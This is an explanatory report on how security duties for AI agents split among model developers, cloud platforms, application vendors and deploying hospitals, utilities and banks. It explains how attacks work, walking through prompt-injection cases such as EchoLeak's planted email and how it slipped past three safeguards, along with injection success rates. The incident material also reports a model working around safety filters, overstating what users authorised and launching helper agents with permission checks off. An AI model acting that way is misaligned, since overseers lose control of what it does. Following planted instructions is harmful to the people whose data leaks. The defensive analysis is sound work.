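# Dividing Security Duties Between AI Model Developers and the Hospitals, Utilities and Banks That Deploy Their Models

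## Who stands between an AI model and a hospital, utility or bank?

Hospitals, utilities and banks increasingly run services on artificial intelligence (AI) that other companies built. Usually one company trained the underlying model, another owns the computers it runs on, and a third wrote the software that staff use. Security duties are the tasks of keeping attackers out of such a system, keeping confidential information inside it, and limiting the damage when either fails. The division of these duties is disputed because several of the companies could often have prevented the same failure, and laws, contracts and technical standards differ on which of them should have.

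The dispute matters most for critical infrastructure, meaning government-designated services whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. An electricity network is one example, since water pumps and card payments stop working soon after the power fails.

### The supply chain

A model developer trains an AI model and offers it to others; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. A platform provider, usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft, hosts models on its machines and supplies tools for checking identities, logging activity and keeping each customer's data separate. An application vendor sells a product built on someone else's model. The deploying organisation is the hospital, utility or bank that uses the product in its own operations.

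Drafting replies to patients with AI involves all four parties. Epic is an American company that sells software hospitals use to keep electronic health records. In April 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced that Epic would build OpenAI's models into that software through Microsoft's Azure cloud, with drafted replies among the first uses. OpenAI was the model developer, Microsoft the platform provider, Epic the application vendor, and UW Health, a hospital group in Wisconsin, one of the deploying organisations.

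The AI supply chain is less tidy than the word "chain" suggests. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat it as a network in which an upstream organisation supplies something that a downstream one needs for its own AI work. They started from 36 large model companies, used software to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and identified about 9,700 organisations. The real network is presumably larger, because private deals do not show up in public documents.

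Companies also hold several roles at once. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI is a research laboratory, supplies models to others and runs its own chatbot. Epic has moved from applications towards models. HIT Consultant, a health technology news site, reports that Epic has announced Agent Factory, a platform on which hospitals build and monitor their own AI agents, and Curiosity, a family of medical models that Epic trained on anonymised patient records. AWS hosts other firms' models. It also sells hospitals a finished telephone assistant, which Pennic (2026) describes in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI market heats up* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft all launched health products between January and March 2026.

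A company's role depends on what it does in a particular system. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, therefore counts a company that leaks what users typed into its product as the deployer of that processing, even if it also developed the product.

A single vendor can stand between an AI model and a great many hospitals. Epic says its software is installed in more than 3,700 hospitals and 45,000 clinics, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*, and that more than 85% of its customers use its AI. These are Epic's own figures, but even if the true share were half that, its design decisions would probably affect more than a thousand hospitals.

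The word "deployer" has different meanings in different sources, so readers can easily assign a duty to the wrong organization. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a deployer uses an AI system "under its authority", while a provider develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The hospital is therefore a deployer, and its application vendor is a provider. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for the company that adapts a model for a particular use, which is usually the application vendor, and calls the hospital a "user".

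Other schemes cut the chain more finely. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies three roles in the AI Act. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists eight in CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from five. The names line up roughly like this:

| Role | EU AI Act | CoSAI | Cloud Security Alliance |
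| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | provider of a general-purpose AI model | model provider | model provider |
| Platform provider | none of the three roles | AI platform provider | cloud service provider |
| Application vendor | provider of an AI system | application developer | application provider |
| Deploying organisation | deployer | AI system governance; AI system users | AI customer |

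### Three ways to obtain a model

The simplest way for a hospital, utility or bank to use an AI model is to buy a finished product, such as Microsoft's Copilot office assistant. The supplier runs everything from the hardware to the user interface. The customer configures the product, decides which staff may use it and chooses what data to put into it. According to CoSAI, the drawbacks are that the customer sees little of how the model behaves or what went into its training, and depends on the supplier's safety systems.

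The customer may not know how many companies are involved. Microsoft offers Anthropic's models inside its products with Anthropic as a "subprocessor", a supplier that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's terms. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), the data leaves Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mostly in the United States. Microsoft switched Anthropic's models on by default for commercial customers in January 2026, except in the EU, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. In June 2026 it added OpenAI as a subprocessor, and some Copilot requests can now run on OpenAI's own infrastructure (Berry, 2026). A bank that signed with one supplier in 2025 could have three or four handling its requests a year later.

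An organisation can instead build its own application on a hosted model, through a service such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The platform provider supplies the machines, a catalogue of models and some basic safeguards. The organisation writes the application, chooses the model and decides what the application is allowed to access. The organisation therefore takes on the application vendor's role and needs people who can do that job.

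The remaining option is to run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published for anyone to download. If the model runs on rented cloud machines, CoSAI makes the customer responsible for nearly every layer above the hardware. If it runs in the organisation's own data centre, no cloud company is involved and patients' messages can stay in the building. The developer's training choices still shape how the model behaves, but the developer cannot watch for attacks on a copy it does not host, or replace a flawed version by itself.

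### Agents, and how they fail

Unlike a plain chat model, which only produces text, an AI agent can also use tools and permissions to take actions. Amazon's telephone assistant, for example, checks a caller's identity against the health record and then books the appointment. Cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom list the parts of an agent as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Once a model has tools, a hallucination (a confident falsehood from the model) can become a concrete failure rather than only incorrect text, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026).

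Tools also bring in more companies. Landi (2026) reports in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that Epic launched Connectors in October 2026 to let its agents read from and act in other firms' applications. In 2027, Epic plans to let outside agents into its own software. Outside developers and hospital customers have complained that they struggled to get the access or help they needed from Epic. Deans (2026) reports in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that an Epic executive replied that the choice of applications is up to hospitals and their patients, and that Epic cannot act as gatekeeper for all of them.

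Prompt injection is text in a model's input, or prompt, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system, as when a customer got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. In indirect injection, the text is in a document, email or web page that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Both forms are hard to stop because models have no firm boundary between instructions and data.

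Data leakage means confidential information reaches someone not entitled to it, through an AI system or its supplier. If a bank's chatbot tells one customer another customer's balance, it has leaked data, even if no attacker was involved.

Agent misuse is harmful use of an agent's permissions, whether an attacker or an insider directs it or the agent exceeds its instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical insider who asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. In their example of an agent exceeding its instructions, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

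Injection, misuse and leakage can all occur in one event. For example, an instruction hidden in an email could make an agent misuse its mail account to leak a list of patients.

### Responsible, accountable, liable

The party responsible for a task does it, the accountable party answers for whether it was done, and the liable party must legally pay when it fails. Suppose a contractor checks a bank's access logs every week. The contractor is responsible for the checks, and the bank is accountable for them to its banking supervisor. If the contractor misses an intrusion and customers lose money, a court might find either or both of them liable.

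CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component of an AI system, however many share the work. But it confuses accountability with responsibility when it calls its scheme an accountability framework and, in the same sentence, offers it as the answer to who is responsible. This confusion is common and worth checking for in contracts.

Courts can ignore such schemes. In a case that CoSAI cites, a Canadian airline's chatbot promised a customer something that contradicted the airline's bereavement fare policy. The airline declined to honour the promise, and a tribunal ordered it to pay the customer $812.02.

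### A hospital assistant

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 weeks in 2024 when a large Dutch academic hospital used a system of the kind Microsoft and Epic had announced. One OpenAI model sorted each incoming message into one of four categories, each with its own prompt. The prompt combined written instructions, the patient's message and chart items such as age, allergies, medication and future appointments. A second model, GPT-4, then drafted a reply. The clinician saw the message and the draft side by side and could start from the draft or a blank page, but could not send the draft directly. Epic managed all traffic with the models under its contracts, and staff at third parties such as Microsoft could not review it.

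Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, and in more than half of those they kept less than a tenth of the draft's wording. So at least in a short trial with volunteers, they did not simply approve the drafts. Other hospitals also have clinicians check drafts. At WashU, the medical school in St. Louis that shares an Epic system with the hospital group BJC HealthCare, a clinician always reviews, edits or discards the draft.

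A hypothetical assistant could go one step further by booking appointments as well as reading patients' messages and records and drafting replies. An application vendor built it on another company's model, which runs in the cloud. When a patient writes, the vendor's software picks out relevant parts of the record, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns a draft and, if the patient needs to be seen, a request to use the booking tool. A clinician reviews the draft before it is sent, but the booking takes effect at once, which makes the assistant an agent.

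*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) sorts the parts of AI systems in critical applications into data, models, programs and infrastructure. The assistant has all four, and control over them looks like this:

| Component | Data it touches | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient portal and inbox | messages and attachments | the hospital runs it; patients write the content |
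| Patient record | diagnoses, medication, allergies, letters from other clinics | the hospital |
| Assistant software, which selects extracts and assembles the prompt | messages, record extracts, drafts | the application vendor; the hospital chooses among the settings on offer |
| Standing instructions in the prompt | none of their own, but they steer the use of everything else | the application vendor, sometimes together with the hospital |
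| Model | the whole prompt, while it generates an answer | the model developer trains and updates it; the vendor picks the version |
| Cloud hosting | prompts and answers in transit, and any stored copies | the platform provider runs it; the vendor configures it |
| Booking tool and the assistant's account | names, appointment types, free slots | the vendor builds the connection; the hospital grants the permissions |
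| Review screen | the message and the draft | the vendor designs it; the clinician decides what to send |
| Activity logs | potentially a copy of all of the above | the platform provider, the vendor and the hospital each hold a part |

Outsiders' text reaches the assistant in at least two ways, through messages that any patient with an account can write and through letters from other clinics in the health record. Using the assistant also seems to conflict with advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Booking an appointment may count as low-risk, but health records are among the most sensitive kinds of data.

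Control of the standing instructions, or prompts, varies most from place to place, even between hospitals with much the same tool. In the Dutch trial, medical and technical experts from several centres wrote the prompts. The clinicians who relied on the prompts had no access to them, and an agreement with Epic kept the researchers from publishing them. Snider (2026) describes Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, as tailoring prompts to different specialties itself.

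## Which failures can each party prevent?

At present, nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, not even the model's developer. But developers and deployers can do much to limit its consequences, and ordinary engineering can prevent some other failures, such as an assistant showing one patient another patient's record.

### Why a model confuses instructions with data

The hypothetical hospital assistant's prompt mixes its vendor's instructions with text from patients and other clinics. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token from all the ones before it. This procedure has no built-in rule that the vendor's sentences are commands and a letter from another clinic is only information. If the letter contains a line telling the assistant to book every free slot next week, the model may send that request to the booking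 tool.

Developers train their models to give the vendor's instructions priority, and vendors can wrap outside text in tags that label it as data. Both measures help, but the model learned what the tags mean from examples, so it usually but not always follows them. An attacker can keep rewording a text until the attack works.

David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because a language model has no separation between commands and data to enforce, so prompt injection may never have a complete cure. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and for years attackers could type a fragment of it into a web form and have the database run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by having the program send the database a command with gaps in it and supply the values for the gaps separately. The database never runs those values as commands, whatever they contain.

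In a confused-deputy attack, someone with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to act on their behalf. Engineers can normally repair the program, but with a language model they can only reduce how often it is confused and how much damage results. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

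A bank that finds an SQL injection flaw in a vendor's product can reasonably demand that the vendor remove it, but an honest vendor would have to refuse the same demand for prompt injection. David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### How often attacks succeed

A system card is the report that a developer publishes on a new model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September release, has detailed figures on how often attackers got the model to follow a planted instruction:

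| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks from public competitions, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | not reported |
| The same attacks | 15 | 1.0% | not reported |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |
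| Operating a desktop | 200 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of attempts; 0 of 110 scenarios |

The safeguards are probes that inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the model's actions if they look dangerous.

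In the coding tests, the attacker is an AI system that the security firm Gray Swan trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked. Anthropic calls this setup very permissive, since real attackers usually do not know the target system and risk detection if they try 200 times. But rehearsal is plausible when the target is a widely sold product. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes a proprietary coding assistant that gave detailed feedback even when an injection failed. Because the assistant was open to the public, attackers could have practised on their own projects before attacking anyone else's.

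Longer training on more varied attacks made the stronger attacker far more successful. On the same 40 scenarios, Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, gave way in 2.68% of attempts by the earlier attacker and 90.93% by the stronger one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tuned its attacks to each of 12 defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

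The 0% for browsing deserves some caution. Anthropic generated those attacks by testing an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer safeguards. Even with no successes in 110 scenarios, attacks of that kind could have a true success rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials).

A customer may also get a different model from the one it chose. When Fable 5.1's filters for hacking or biology content trip, an older model answers instead, usually Opus 4.8. In the test with the earlier coding attacker, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests, and every attack that succeeded without probes went through it. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic had earlier found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust to injection than its predecessor, though safeguards closed the gap. The switch made no measurable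 difference on the competition attacks, so the problem may be confined to certain kinds of work. Where it does occur, the cause is a filter that the developer installed for another purpose, and a hospital or its vendor can do little except test for it.

Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) then announced the successor to Fable 5.1.

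Progress has been uneven. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a desktop environment succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. By September, the success rates were tiny for desktop use but alarming for coding. The models and attackers differed, so these results don't show a clean trend, but a utility that had decided in February that coding agents were the safe kind would have had to reconsider.

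Comparing developers is harder. On the competition attacks, the best non-Anthropic model was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which gave way within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. Most others did so between 24% and 53% of the time. These figures come from Anthropic's card. Gray Swan ran the tests, but it tested rivals through their public services, with whatever safeguards those included. OpenAI's card for the older GPT-5.2 describes testing against known attacks, and Anthropic warns that fixed collections of such attacks can give a false sense of security. Updating the collection can also change the results. The Decoder gave Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts as 2.0%, while the September card, with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, gave it as 4.8%. Some of that rise may come from other changes to the test.

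### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells an observer nothing about the next. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

For Fable 5.1 with probes on, against the earlier coding attacker, p was 2.05% and n was 200. The formula gives 1 − 0.9795^200, or about 98%. In the actual test, the attacker broke 18 of 40 scenarios (45%).

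The gap arises because the attempts were not independent. Attacks succeeded repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others, and in a scenario where 100 attempts have failed, the next will probably fail too. When success rates vary between scenarios, putting the average rate into the formula overestimates how many scenarios attackers will breach. The formula can also underestimate that number, because an attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

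Planted text that works against one hospital's assistant will probably work against every hospital with the same product and similar settings. Anthropic gives the example of an email that an attacker sends to a thousand inboxes, where it hijacks every agent that summarises it. For an application vendor with hundreds of customers, the per-attempt success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm attacks could do on the worst day.

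### Defences around the model

Which parties can apply a defence depends on where in the system it operates. Teaching a model to refuse planted instructions requires the ability to train it, so usually only the developer can do this. Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *A2AS* that engineers who build on another company's model cannot use this method. The developer, the platform provider and the vendor can all filter incoming text, but filters slow the system down and become less effective unless someone keeps updating them. David C is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

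The application vendor can design the software to limit what a confused model can do, an option the other parties mostly lack. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known design of this sort. It divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. A quarantined model extracts values from the untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a policy.

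For the hospital assistant, the clinic would have to define the task in advance, for example "draft a reply and, if the patient needs to be seen, request one appointment for this patient". The planted line in the letter could still corrupt what the quarantined model extracts, perhaps by making a routine case look urgent. But it could not add 50 bookings, because the program has no step for them.

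On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, against 84% for an undefended agent. It struggles when the next step depends on what a document contains, because the privileged model has to write the program without reading the document. Neelou and colleagues add that CaMeL takes extra time and computing, and that vendors must restructure their applications to use it, which they consider impractical in many cases. However, they are promoting a rival framework that partly consists of instructions telling the model to reject malicious input. Those instructions rely on the model's own judgement, which is the weakness they criticise in other defences. For an agent that can move a bank's money, completing seven fewer tasks in a hundred seems a reasonable trade for CaMeL's guarantees.

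The layers that Anthropic describes in its own products make a successful attack less likely but don't guarantee protection. Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat both the probes and the action classifier independently. If each missed one attack in 20, and the misses were independent, one attack in 400 would get past both. But an attacker can look for texts that fool both at once, so the real rate could be higher. A vendor that builds its own agent on the bare model should also check whether it gets these layers.

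### Four routes for leaked data

A hospital's data can leak through its suppliers. Some company's machine has to process each prompt in readable form, and the developer, the platform provider and the vendor may each keep a copy for billing, debugging or spotting abuse. A break-in at any of them can expose the data. If the developer trains on the prompts, the model may also repeat fragments of them to other users. Each company can prevent these leaks from the copies it holds by deleting them promptly and not training on them. The hospital can choose its suppliers and settings and send less data, but beyond that it mostly has to rely on its suppliers' promises, because it cannot inspect a developer's servers.

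Over-broad retrieval can expose confidential records without an attacker or a fault in the model. Many assistants search an organisation's files and paste the results into the prompt. If the software searches with its own wide permissions instead of those of the person asking, a receptionist's question about a patient may bring back psychiatric notes. The vendor can prevent this by making the software search with the user's permissions, but only if the hospital has set those permissions correctly. Files that staff carelessly shared over the years without anyone noticing become much easier to find once an assistant searches everything.

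The platform also has to isolate customers from one another. In a second product, a service for building agents, Eykholt and colleagues found that stored data remained after the session that created it ended, so one user could potentially access another's data.

An attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text the attacker controls, and has some way to send the data out. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, combined all three. Software that automatically loads web content can send data out even without an email account. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. A hospital can't realistically refuse letters from other clinics, and an assistant without patient data is not much use, so the outgoing channel is usually the one to close.

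A nurse who pastes a discharge summary into a public chatbot sends it to a company that may have no contract with the hospital, and the hospital's own suppliers never see it. The hospital can block such sites on its own computers but not on the nurse's phone. Giving staff an approved tool that works reasonably well probably helps more than banning public chatbots.

### Limiting what an agent can do

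No one can guarantee that an agent won't follow the wrong instructions, so David C advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. The post also cites a rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes information from that party. Under this rule, the hospital assistant may book an appointment for the patient whose message it is reading, since she could book one herself, but it may not search other patients' records while her message is in the prompt. The vendor has to build the rule into the software, and the hospital has to avoid giving the assistant an account with broader access just because it is convenient.

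Defences against injection do not stop an insider who directly asks the agent to do harm, but the developer can train the model to refuse. Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5.1 on 112 harmful computer tasks, including surveillance and unauthorised data collection, without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The model refused 85.71%, so about one request in seven got through. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared, despite its good injection results. A clever insider's request may also not look malicious. Deleting old log files, for example, is usually routine maintenance, and a bank is better placed than any model developer to know who should be asking for it.

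Agents also exceed their instructions even when no one intends harm. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use caught Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, working around safety filters and broken permission checks. Sometimes it overstated what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. These behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Still, permission checks belong in software that the agent cannot alter, and a utility should not rely on a prompt instruction to keep an agent away from its pumps.

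Human approval offers less protection than it appears to, because the approver may not see everything the model reads. The coding assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested began work when a project's owner tagged a reported bug. Its development team told them that by tagging a report, users were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But an outsider could add text to the report that the assistant would read and that did not show on the owner's screen.

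An approval step works better when the approver sees the result. The clinician who reviews a drafted reply has a fair chance of noticing if it is odd, whatever the cause, but no one reviews the assistant's bookings this way.

Isolation means running the agent where it can reach only what the task requires. Eykholt and colleagues found it lacking in both products they tested. From inside the coding assistant, they could reach storage holding copies of other projects, and the agent-building service placed no limits on outgoing connections. One team said it had assumed its cloud infrastructure was safe because that infrastructure had long hosted ordinary applications. The makers of the agent-building service said they had set few restrictions because they expected users to add safeguards before putting agents to real use. A customer could easily have assumed the safeguards were already in place.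 Two tests cannot show how common such gaps are, but both products came from companies with formal security reviews.

Logs mostly help after an attack. David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call, and watching for failed calls, because attackers usually need several tries. The agent's own account can't replace these logs, because a hijacked agent may leave the planted action out of its closing summary or give an innocent-sounding reason for it. For the hospital assistant, someone also has to combine the parts of the log that different parties hold.

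### Who can do what

In the table below, a party can "prevent" a failure if it can practically rule it out in the system concerned, usually by giving up some function. It can "limit" a failure if it can make it rarer or less harmful, and "detect" a failure if it can only notice it. The model developer can mostly just limit failures, while the vendor and the deploying organisation can prevent more of them because they decide what the model can access. Which party could prevent a failure most cheaply, known in law as the least-cost avoider, is a separate question.

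| Failure | Model developer | Platform provider | Application vendor | Deploying organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted text steers the model | limit: training, probes | limit: input filters | limit: labels, filters | limit: fewer outside sources |
| The steered model takes a harmful action | limit: action filters | limit: isolation | prevent: fixed plan, no risky tools | prevent: withhold the permission |
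| A supplier keeps or trains on data | prevent, for its own copies | prevent, for its own copies | prevent, for its own copies | limit: choice of supplier, less data |
| Retrieval shows a user forbidden records | no practical role | prevent, between customers | prevent, if access rights are correct | limit: correct the access rights |
| Injection sends data out | limit: training, probes | limit: block outgoing connections | prevent: close the outgoing channel | prevent: withhold the data or the channel |
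| Staff paste data into outside tools | limit, if it runs the tool: short retention | no practical role | limit: offer a usable alternative | limit: approved tools, blocking |
| An insider misuses the agent | limit: refusals | detect: activity logs | limit: approval steps | limit: narrow permissions, log review |
| The agent exceeds its instructions | limit: training | limit: isolation | prevent, for actions that its code blocks | prevent, for actions it gives no permission for |

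## What happened in documented incidents?

In most of the well-documented incidents so far, the failure was outside the AI model. Of the five cases below, only EchoLeak depended on a model following planted instructions. The others came from a coding error, stolen access keys, a database left open to the internet, and an employee who put customers' data into a tool the bank had not approved.

The amount of proven harm also varies. A researcher demonstration shows that an attack works, but has no known victims. An exploited flaw is one that an attacker has used against real targets. A confirmed loss means that confidential data reached someone not entitled to it. Two of the cases fit none of these labels and are better called exposures, because a fault left real data unprotected but nobody has shown that an outsider took it.

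### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that a stranger could steal information from those files by sending the employee a single email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions in it, and put confidential details from the files into its answer in a form that the employee's software sent out automatically. The employee did not have to click on anything, and the answer would not mention the email because the email included an instruction not to mention it.

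Researchers demonstrated the flaw known as EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three Microsoft safeguards that it got past. A classifier that looks for planted instructions missed the email because it read like an ordinary business request. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers overlooked one way of writing them. The third safeguard, a list of approved web addresses, included a Microsoft Teams service that would forward a request to an address not on the list. That last failure had little to do with AI, since a feature of one Microsoft product had undone a protection in another.

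Customers could not have changed any of these safeguards. A hospital could have limited which files Copilot could reach, or switched Copilot off, but it had no particular reason to until the flaw became public on 11 June, about five months after Aim reported it. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready is normal practice, and here it probably protected more people than it endangered.

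Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Customers can do little to check such statements. In ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration by researchers, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from a Gmail inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the outgoing request came from the service's side, so neither the user's browser nor the employer's monitoring could have recorded it. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August, again with no known victims.

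Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing actual data theft from a working product. That seems too strong, because the attack had no known victims and the method was not very new. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, treats it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, including Copilot itself. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot collect data from an inbox and hide it in a link, though the user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed that in July 2024, and Aim found EchoLeak in Copilot six months later.

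### Copilot and the confidential labels

In early 2026, a coding error in Microsoft's Copilot exposed confidential emails. Organisations can label an email confidential and set data loss prevention policies that keep Copilot from using it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Copilot's chat feature summarised labelled emails in the Sent and Drafts folders anyway. Sent emails often quote the messages they answer, so incoming mail was presumably affected too.

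Customers noticed the bug before Microsoft announced it, and first reported it on 21 January, according to *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (Freestone, 2026). Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February and had not finished by mid-month. The United Kingdom's National Health Service flagged the bug internally, but this does not mean that patients' data leaked. By late February, Microsoft had not said how many organisations the bug affected.

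The customers in this case had done their part by correctly labelling the emails and writing the rules, but Microsoft's software did not enforce either. A deploying organisation's access controls work only if the underlying code enforces them, and only Microsoft could repair that code.

CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that Microsoft said nobody saw messages they could not already open. If so, no data leaked in the usual sense, because someone who asks for a summary of her own sent mail learns nothing she was not allowed to know. But if an organisation applied the label to keep a legal memo away from AI processing altogether, the label failed.

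### Salesloft Drift

The theft of data through Drift in August 2025 was a large, confirmed loss. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its supplier, Salesloft, connected it to other software those companies used, mainly Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. Each connection relied on an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program access another without a password. Salesloft held the tokens for all its customers.

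The attackers started with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies store program code, rather than with a chatbot. They had access to the account between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's part of Amazon's cloud and took customers' tokens, according to CyberScoop. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to export records from one Salesforce customer after another. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

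*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, concludes that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. After each export, they searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud access keys that could open other systems. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift.

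On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft's alert that day told customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention that the tokens had already been stolen. According to The Record, Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, on 23 August. The thefts had begun 15 days earlier. Google published its warning on 26 August and extended it two days later from Salesforce to everything connected to Drift.

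Revoking the tokens ended the thefts, but the stolen passwords could still be used, so each customer had to search its own records for secrets and replace them. The records stolen from Cloudflare were support cases, in which its customers had sometimes included logs and passwords. CyberScoop reports that Cloudflare found 104 access tokens for its own services in those records, replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. It then wrote to the customers whose data the attackers had taken. Cloudflare said that it was "responsible for the choice of tools we use" and apologised.

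Few companies in the chain accepted that their own product was at fault. Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform and no compromise of Google Workspace itself. Cloudflare said its services and infrastructure were untouched. SecurityWeek reports that Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. The first two statements are easy to accept, but Salesloft's is harder because the attackers took the tokens from Drift's own cloud environment. Even if Drift's code was sound, Salesloft had let a break-in at a code repository lead to the theft of hundreds of customers' tokens.

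Salesloft could therefore have prevented the theft most directly, but customers could have reduced its size by giving Drift narrower access and keeping passwords out of support records. CyberScoop notes that former Drift customers also lost data, which suggests that some connections stayed active after the contracts ended. An organisation that stops using a tool can usually cancel the tool's access itself, but this is easy to forget.

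No AI model failed in this incident, and an old-fashioned chatbot with the same connections would have lost the same data. Because it involved stolen credentials, the incident is more like the cloud breaches at Capital One and Snowflake's customers than like EchoLeak. It is still relevant to AI agents because they need the same kind of credentials, often with permission to change records as well as read them.

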